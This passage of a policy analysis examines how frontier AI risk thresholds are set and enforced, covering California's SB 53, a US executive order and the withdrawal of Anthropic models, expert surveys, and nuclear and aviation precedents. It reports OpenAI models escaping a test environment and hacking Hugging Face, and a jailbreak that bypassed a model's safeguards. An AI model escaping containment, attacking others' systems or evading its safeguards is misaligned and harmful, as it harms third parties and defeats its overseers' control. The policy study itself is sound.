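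The alleged breach is plausible but unproven. OpenAI conceded that its text could support the stricter reading, and it published its narrower reading only when it released the model. Both facts are good evidence for the complaint. If the case went to court, a judge would have to choose between what OpenAI meant and what a reasonable reader would understand. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the reader's understanding. OpenAI could also argue that it never found the model to be High and applied the rating only as a precaution, because it could not rule the capability out. A court might hesitate to punish OpenAI on the basis of a precautionary rating, since that would give companies a reason to avoid such ratings.

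The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, it had not announced any action on the complaint.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The dispute over autonomy resumed in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, asked where the missing safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*).

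Several experts thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the threshold, but noted that it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had crossed the threshold. The article calls OpenAI's framework a voluntary commitment, but SB 53 may have made it binding.

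The attack did not trigger the law's reporting rule. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls the gap a mistake.

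In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also voluntarily paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

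State officials used their general investigative powers instead. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter from several states to OpenAI. California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Investigators may be able to obtain internal assessments that show whether OpenAI's staff thought the models had crossed a threshold. As of early December, California had not announced a penalty under SB 53. The New York law and the framework duty in Illinois have not yet taken effect.

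### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Supporters of SB 53 cite the disclosure it requires as well as its fines. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, argues that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they regulate too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, which the state can check and use to write better rules. Some contributors to the report have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the outcome, including one at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives incident reports.

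This argument is somewhat persuasive for thresholds. As more companies publish their tests and explain changes to their frameworks, legislators can see which thresholds are practical and which ones companies abandon. A later law could then require every developer to comply with the best ones.

There may be much less evidence on incidents. The state's first annual summary is due from January 2027, but it will combine the reports and remove companies' names, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The rule did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so it will probably miss other informative failures. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and needs better ways to check companies' claims.

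The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, reaches a similar conclusion in John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Another AEI writer, Howell (2026), objects to the focus on developers. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters just as much, and that developers cannot manage the risks alone. A hospital or bank can deploy a model badly even if the model is well below every threshold its developer has set. But a bank's regulator is poorly placed to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, so rules for the industries that use AI cannot replace thresholds for developers.

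### Does the law reward vague promises?

Johnston described SB 53's minimum requirements as little more than adopting a safety plan of one's choice and being honest about it. If a state penalises companies only for breaking their promises, they have a reason to make vague promises that are hard to break. Suppose one developer sets its threshold at 20 points of uplift, another sets it at "significant" uplift, and each releases a model that adds 25 points with no new safeguards. The attorney general has a simple case against the first developer, but the second, which took the same risk, can argue that 25 points is not "significant".

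The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that this worry is realistic. OpenAI defended itself by citing the ambiguity of its own text and said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. That would make the framework clearer but would settle the ambiguity in favour of the weaker requirement. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, so the timing is only weak evidence that the law influenced the decision, but the law had made it riskier to leave such a promise in a framework.

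SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, and omitting that description is a separate violation. However, a general description would probably satisfy this requirement, and no court has yet decided how much detail is enough.

The ban on misleading statements is a better safeguard. Loose wording would be a poor defence if internal records showed that staff considered the uplift significant while the company told the public it was not. Such a case would depend on finding those records, so protection for employees who report problems is especially important.

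The fines, such as a possible $1 million penalty, are also small enough that a company with good reasons to write a precise threshold, such as giving its staff clear instructions, is unlikely to abandon it. But fines that small are also unlikely, on their own, to make a company hold back a valuable model.

States could discourage vague thresholds without choosing a level of risk themselves. They could require every threshold to name the test, the result that counts as crossing and the action that follows, much as the EU's Code already calls for measurable tiers. A company whose threshold is "significant" uplift would then have to choose a number. It could still choose a high one, but the public and its competitors could see it, and the attorney general could enforce it.

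## Thresholds set by government and the power to stop a release

Even if every state required developers to put a number in their thresholds, the developers would still choose the number. A government could instead set the number itself and keep any model that exceeds it off the market. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although the government had published no such limit.

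### Who bears the harm

The main argument for a public limit is that a developer collects much of the profit from a release, while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects to earn $2 billion from a model whose misuse will do $3 billion of damage on average, and that the company will bear $500 million of that damage through lawsuits and lost customers. The release leaves the company $1.5 billion better off and costs everyone else $2.5 billion. A public body would have a reason to count the whole $3 billion, though it would also count what users gain, which might justify the release.

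A limit that covers every developer would also help keep competitors from relaxing their safeguards in response to each other. If the law allows no company to let through more than 1% of misuse, a company cannot justify exceeding that limit by pointing to a careless competitor. Anthropic rewrote its own threshold for new weapons two weeks before a launch, which a company could not do with a legal limit.

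Some companies that such a law would restrict say they want one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also says that some capabilities could become "too consequential to remain subject to unilateral private decision-making or control". Companies seldom ask for rules that could stop their own products, so these statements carry some weight, though a company may also favour a rule because it would hurt its rivals more.

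### Capture, expertise and speed

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised that suspicion when he called a plan published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large firms can benefit from strict rules because they can more easily afford to comply. If compliance costs $50 million a year (another invented figure), that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10% for one that takes in $500 million. Legislators can exempt smaller companies, as California does from its framework duty, but a small company with a dangerous model then escapes the limit.

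Regulatory capture is also a risk because governments need the industry's knowledge. Microsoft suggests that governments build on standards the industry is already developing and involve industry experts from the start, while keeping authority over requirements and important decisions. Lorica (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, 2026) accepts that regulators will need technical input from AI companies but does not think the companies should write their own rules. A government can reduce this risk by publishing the limit and the reasons for it, so that smaller companies and independent scientists can object to them.

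Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, also expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. Private firms could do the testing instead, but he points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage investments received top grades. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation with independent standards and a long history of testing how products fail. Such a body would help a government find out what a model can do, but officials would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. That decision depends less on engineering skill than on who has the authority to make it for the public.

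Speed is a harder problem. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A 30-day government review that began only after the company finished its own tests would have taken up at least half of the time between them. Officials could avoid some of the delay by testing early versions alongside the company's staff. But delay has safety risks of its own, particularly in cybersecurity, because it keeps a model from the people who repair software as well as those who would attack it. A limit written into a statute could also go out of date before legislators changed it, so a law would probably have to let a regulator revise the tests and levels.

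### What two surveys of experts found

Experts have supported limits set by someone other than the company, but they have been less keen on limits that governments set alone. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination on whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. One measure was for a third party to set clear red lines for risk or capability that, if crossed, would immediately halt a model's development or deployment. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would work, depending on the risk. Agreement was somewhat higher for outside audits before release, at 62% to 87%, and highest for reporting of safety incidents, at 70% to 91%.

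Almost all the experts (97%) thought such red lines were technically feasible, though at least 91% said the same of every measure on the list. They answered on the assumption that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Much of the case against government limits is that these conditions will not hold. The results therefore show that most of these experts thought a well-run limit would help, but not whether they expected limits to be run well. Only about six of the 76 worked in industry.

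Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked more directly who should set thresholds. The team, from GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Of those who gave their sector, between a fifth and just over a quarter came from each of academia, government, business and civil society. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and about 127 answered the question on who should set thresholds.

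| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together, for example with governments setting the outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts most disliked the arrangement that produced nearly all of today's thresholds. For checking whether a model has exceeded a threshold, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or companies (0.79). They also agreed strongly that government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), although the researchers warn that some experts may have misunderstood that statement. The answers suggest that the experts would have a mixed panel set the threshold, accredited third parties test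 the model against it and the government enforce it.

Survey participants were apparently more willing to stop a model because of a capability it has demonstrated than because of its estimated risk. They were evenly split, with an average of 0.00, on a strict rule that a company may not release a model whose estimated risk is too high. They favoured further scrutiny of such a model instead (1.49), much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. (Jonas Schuett worked on both papers.) But they agreed that a company should pause development if a model crosses a red line (1.27), which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

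Respondents from the private sector were less enthusiastic about outside involvement. Their answers on whether a company should notify an independent public body after exceeding a capability threshold averaged 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

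### The June order and its secret threshold

In the spring of 2026, the US government was considering something close to a licence for AI models. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that President Trump was due to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed course after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. If so, the industry used its influence to weaken the order, though Sacks later accused Anthropic of wanting rules that were too strong.

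The president signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

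This threshold resembles the EU's compute threshold more than it resembles the limits in company frameworks, because it selects models for closer scrutiny. The order does not define any level of hacking ability as unacceptable or require a developer to hold back a model that reaches it. Under the order alone, a company could let the government test a model and still release it after learning that the results were alarming. The only danger the order covers is cyberattacks.

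### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a different power to direct the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

The government did not cite a published threshold. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the Commerce Department's letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. The department relied on an export rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and on a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. It did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The secret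 threshold may not have existed yet, since officials had until 1 August to produce it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained no limit for hacking, so the government could not have held the company to its own limit either.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak. The company reviewed a demonstration in which someone bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and found a few minor software flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in making the problem sound small, and the letter contained nothing that outsiders could compare with its account.

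It is also doubtful that export law covers what the government did. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, but "release" has usually meant handing over something like source code. People who use Fable 5 receive its answers but never the model itself. The department could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this argument because the same rules do not treat finished software as a release, even though a skilled person can work backward from it to the source code. By 23 June, another company had filed a lawsuit challenging the directive.

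The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. These conditions concern the company's conduct and do not include a level of capability or residual risk, so they do not show whether the government thought the models had become safer or had never been very dangerous.

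OpenAI was launching GPT-5.6 at the same time. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release the model to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public did not learn what standard GPT-5.6 had failed to meet on 26 June or how it met that standard 12 days later.

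OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Think tanks on both the left and the right concluded that the voluntary programme was not really voluntary. The progressive Center for American Progress called it licensing in all but name, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described a de facto system of preapproval. Two cases within a month are limited evidence of a permanent system, though Lutnick's warning gave every developer a reason to expect more cases.

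### A release gate without a public standard

The order did not require the administration to publish the finished framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out, and the framework stayed secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, noted that the details would be known only to participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

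In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, still listed basic questions about the framework as unanswered, including which models it covers, who can see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for outside testing because the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

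Without a standard, a developer cannot properly decide how much to spend on safeguards. Anthropic says that the US government and other testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The government still ordered the model's withdrawal three days after the release. It may have required that nobody find any jailbreak at all. Anthropic argues that no frontier developer could release a new model under that rule, because every known safeguard fails in some circumstances. Or the government may have required only that nobody find a universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Fable 5 would have passed that test, because no tester had found one.

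The order does let a developer ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. This helps the developer but leaves its competitors, its customers and Congress no better informed.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models, and the public had no way to judge the president's motives for the June decision. The Center for American Progress accepts that the decision may have been legitimate and that another administration might have made the same one. But it worries that a president could approve one company's model and block a rival's, perhaps because his family had invested in the first, and that nobody outside could prove it. Under a published limit, a critic could at least compare both companies' test results with the same number.

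Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability might teach people how to attack real systems, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, or to fail them. Semafor's columnist suspects that the government was not hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to evaluate these models well. Officials could still publish the threshold while keeping the tasks secret. For instance, they could announce that they will not accept a model that breaks into a well-defended company network without human help in more than one attempt in ten, without revealing the design of the test networks. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a similar split, with classified tests and a public measure of computing power or capability so that developers know whether they face a review.

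Open models are the framework's largest known gap. Axios reported that the framework leaves them out and that nothing in it should restrict them once they are on the internet. Raman and colleagues would give open models the widest margin of safety. The US government has built its review around closed models, even though a company can switch those off within hours if the review misses a problem.

### Proposals for a power set by law

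Several recent proposals would give the government a clearer power to intervene. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training. Under this plan, a company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set the requirements and to limit how a president can restrict a model.

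| | Who would set the limit | Who would test | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June order | The director of the National Security Agency, in secret and for hacking only | The government, if the developer agrees | Nothing under the order itself |
| Amodei's plan | The government, at least when it decides which training is too risky | Companies, outside testers and evaluators working inside the companies | Risky training |
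| Microsoft | Governments, through safety standards and graduated limits | Companies, qualified third parties and, for the most advanced models, the government | Release without government testing; if necessary, access to computing power |
| Center for American Progress | Congress, through a framework with clear requirements | Not specified | Any model temporarily, subject to disclosure and review by the courts, and perhaps an override by Congress |

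The three proposals leave the level of acceptable risk to public bodies. This is probably wise for the two company proposals, because a number chosen by Anthropic or Microsoft would strengthen Sacks's objection. Microsoft is most specific about autonomous AI research, where it wants limits to tighten as models do more of the work without human direction, though officials would still have to decide how much autonomy is too much.

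The power to block training would address some dangers that a release gate misses. The break-ins during the summer of 2026 came from models under test, including one that OpenAI had not released, and a company can also use a dangerous model privately to build the next one. But to block training, an official has to rely on a forecast of what the finished model will do, and even companies find such forecasts difficult. Lorica sees some sense in requiring companies to evaluate an internal model before it helps develop its successor, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

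Congress also has several bills to consider, including the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which, according to Tech Policy Press, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. In Britain, a House of Commons committee named missing risk thresholds as the first gap in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November.

A workable law would need a few things that were absent in June. The regulator would publish the threshold and say what happens when a model exceeds it. If it blocked a model, it would tell the company in writing which result was too high. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model, which would protect developers from delays caused by a lack of agency staff. In an emergency, officials could restrict a model first and give reasons within days. Courts would have to act just as quickly, because the controls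 on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days and an ordinary lawsuit takes much longer.

### Limits that cross borders

A national limit cannot stop a developer in another country from releasing a model that exceeds it. The experts in the 2024 survey wanted governments to harmonise thresholds internationally (1.14), but no agreement between governments yet contains a threshold. The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 promises only outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Countries would have to negotiate any threshold as part of that framework.

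Scientists have got further than governments. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on a list of red lines, which Schuett and colleagues summarise. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
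- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

One advantage of these red lines is that people from both of the leading AI powers accepted them. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave as much room for argument as the wording in company frameworks. The line on cyberattacks, for example, concerns what a system is able to do, so a model can cross it before causing any loss. After Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in, it would be hard to show that the most capable models could not cause serious losses. The scientists who wrote the list have no authority to declare that a model has crossed a line or to stop its developer.

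Countries may find it easier to agree on measurements first and limits later. Microsoft proposes compatible specifications for tests, common qualifications for evaluators and joint exercises, so that governments can accept one another's assessments. If British testers found that a model raised novices' success at a weapons task by 25 percentage points, American officials could use the result without repeating the trial, and each government could compare it with its own limit. Developers could still release the model first in the country with the laxest limit, and if they published its weights there, people everywhere could download them.

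## What makes a risk limit enforceable in nuclear power, aviation and AI

Nuclear and aviation regulators have used numerical risk limits for decades but seldom enforce them directly. They use the limits to write more concrete rules or to judge whether an operator has done enough, and they can refuse permission to an operator that has not.

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours comes from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document, as Koessler and colleagues note. Engineers can't check it by flying aeroplanes, because one aeroplane flying continuously would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. They have to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of the parts.

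Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 1,000 flight-hours (invented figures). If the failures are independent, all three systems fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. But if a fire disables all three at once every million hours, the aircraft exceeds the one-in-a-billion limit about a thousandfold. The calculation therefore requires good data on each part and a convincing argument that no single cause will disable several parts at once.

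AI developers also stack safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. If each let through 1% of misuse independently of the others, one attempt in a million would get past all three. But attackers search for prompts that defeat all three, so a developer can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the percentages.

Aviation authorities approve each aircraft design through type certification. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets specific airworthiness requirements before airlines can carry passengers in the aircraft.

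### Two British limits and a duty between them

Britain's published limits for nuclear risk go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. In 1986 the inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE published them in 1988 and later revised them (HSE, 1992).

The current figures come from *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020), published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British nuclear sites. As Koessler and colleagues summarise them, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of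 proportion to its benefit.

Suppose a plant exposes each of 5,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000, and a new filter would halve that risk. Over 40 years, the filter would prevent two deaths on average. The operator must fit it if it costs £2 million, even though the plant is already well below the upper limit, but can probably refuse if it costs £2 billion.

The duty to reduce risk is legally binding, but most of the numerical targets are not. ONR guidance describes the targets for accidents as "akin to reference levels", derived from arguments at public inquiries and from policy statements. One target is higher for rarer faults. Its basic level for people on the site is 20 millisieverts of radiation if the fault is expected more than once in 1,000 years, but 500 millisieverts if it is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

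A similar duty for AI would make the exact threshold less important. A developer whose model was one point below a 20-point limit on uplift would still have to adopt any cheap and effective safeguard. The regulator would need to estimate roughly how much the safeguard helps and what it costs, which is easier than estimating the total risk. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard, if it costs no more, is a weak voluntary version of the same idea.

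### How American safety goals become rules

In 1954, the US Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear plants but did not define it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now applies that standard. According to its history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. Regulators made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. They did not directly address how safe was safe enough or quantify the risk they were accepting.

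After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986 and worked out what they meant in practice over the following years.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| General goals | A plant poses no significant extra risk to individuals, and no more risk to society than other ways of generating electricity |
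| Health objectives | Reactor accidents add at most 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death within a mile of the plant; its operation adds at most 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer within ten miles |
| Release guideline | A large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation |
| Working benchmarks | Core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation; failure of the containment in at most one in ten such accidents |
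| Regulations and licences | Specific requirements for design, construction, testing, operation and maintenance |

The NRC enforces only the last row of the table against individual plants. It decided in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Travers told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that their safety goals were "not a regulation" but had influenced regulatory actions. The NRC presumes that a plant that meets its requirements adequately protects the public, though it can demand more if it learns of a new hazard. It uses the safety goals to judge whether the requirements are strict enough, which resembles the indirect use of risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues prefer.

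The goals also limit what the regulator can demand. If the NRC wants to impose a change on existing reactors beyond what adequate protection requires, it must show that the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Lowering the yearly chance of core damage from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial. AI developers have no such limit to invoke. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the company had no published figure it could use to argue that the demand was excessive.

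Even the NRC could not make every term in its goals precise. It spent years trying to define a "large release" and gave up in 1993, when its staff found that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million frequency, would be far stricter than the health objectives. This did little harm because the NRC could use the working benchmarks in place of the guideline. Companies that write "meaningful" or "significant" uplift into a threshold usually have no such benchmark to use instead.

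An AI regulator could likewise turn a tolerable level of risk into specific requirements. Inspectors would then check, for example, whether a filter is running, whether outsiders have tested it since the last update, and who can copy the model's weights. They would not have to estimate the chance of an attack.

### Eight conditions for enforcement

These examples suggest eight conditions that a regulator needs before it can enforce a risk limit reliably.

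| Condition | What it provides | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A public body that owns the limit | The operator cannot loosen it alone | Mostly missing: companies choose their own limits, and the official US threshold for hacking is secret and only selects models for testing |
| An accepted method of calculation | Both sides can get the same answer | Missing: companies use different tests, baselines and formats |
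| Failure data | The answer reflects experience | Mostly missing: there are few severe incidents, and companies need not report all of them publicly |
| Rights to information and inspection | The regulator sees the operator's evidence | Present in the EU; partial in the United States |
| Expert staff | Somebody can judge that evidence | A few dozen people in the EU |
| Power to withhold permission | Unsafe products stay off the market | No regular approval before release; the EU can order a model's withdrawal |
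| A burden of proof on the operator | Doubt delays the product | Partial: the EU Code requires a written justification, but nobody has to accept it before release |
| Protection for people who report breaches | The regulator learns what the company hides | Present in part in the EU and California |

### Too few staff, and models out of reach

The EU has the broadest powers but few people to use them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Two days later, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official gave Soares (2026) slightly different numbers: 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the compliance team, out of 145 in the whole AI Office.

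Checking four thresholds at each of nine developers twice a year would occupy the entire safety team if the work went at the pace of METR's study of research at Anthropic. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible, but the team has just two to eight people per company even if the Code's safety rules apply to only 5 to 15 companies, as its drafters assumed.

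The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the expansion as already under way. The AI Office has also been slow to fill specialist posts. When the office had just over 125 staff, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had recruited some leading researchers but had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. According to the European Commission, it has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser.

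Access to information is a smaller problem. In its first formal requests, the Commission asked providers how they test for cybersecurity risks, what stops their models from taking unsanctioned actions, and what they do when a model breaches containment, according to Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026). The Commission can also interview a company's staff. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. In the United States, federal testing of models before release is formally voluntary.

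The AI Office covers both American and Chinese companies, but its main sanctions, fines and exclusion from the EU market, have less effect on some of them. The sanctions should matter to OpenAI, which has European customers. A company that earns little in Europe and publishes its weights has less to fear, and an order to withdraw its model would not delete the copies people have already downloaded. A nuclear regulator does not have this problem, because a reactor stays where its owner built it.

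### Protection for people who report breaches

Inspectors cannot be present at every test, so they depend partly on employees to report when a company skips a step. The Commission opened a reporting channel for breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it in any official EU language, and anonymously if they wish (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). EU law also forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of the Act.

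California's law forbids retaliation too, but it mainly protects employees responsible for managing the most severe risks. An engineer outside that group may be the one who sees that a filter is switched off. Vague thresholds weaken both systems, because an employee can easily report that a promised test never happened but will hesitate to report that a risk was not "sufficiently minimized".

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

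Regulators usually put the burden of proof on an operator by requiring a safety case. Under the British system that HSE described, a nuclear licence holder is responsible for safety and must submit a written safety case and update it periodically. The regulator's inspectors decide whether the case is adequate.

EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results* gives an example from nuclear power. Before construction of a proposed British reactor, the developer itself calculated the risks to individuals and society and compared them with the regulator's targets in its safety report. An applicant for a British space launch licence must likewise show in its safety case that it has taken all reasonable steps to make the risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). According to the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, it gets no licence until the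 regulator is satisfied.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier example, an uplift study found a gain of 18 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 28, and the limit was 25. If the regulator must prove that the model exceeds the limit, the developer can release it. If the developer must prove that the model is below the limit, it has to run a larger study or add safeguards first. Raman and colleagues recommend the second arrangement, which they call "affirmative safety".

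A safety case for an AI model might start with the claim that the model, with its safeguards on, does not raise novices' success at a weapons task by 25 points. Supporting claims would cover how much the model helps novices without safeguards and how often the safeguards fail. Critics could then challenge a particular step, for instance by showing that participants in the trial had too little time.

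*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers start a safety case when they plan a training run, keep it up to date after release, and share it with governments. It also asks them to commit to not releasing any future model until its safety case has passed an internal review. This would improve a company's own decisions, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof the way a licence does, because the company still judges its own argument. The safety case in Anthropic's August Risk Report has the same limitation.

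### Who owns and checks the risk inside a company

A regulator also needs to know whom to question when a limit fails, and company frameworks often leave this unclear. Commitment 8 of the EU Code addresses the problem by dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four parts.

| Responsibility | Who would typically hold it | Main task |
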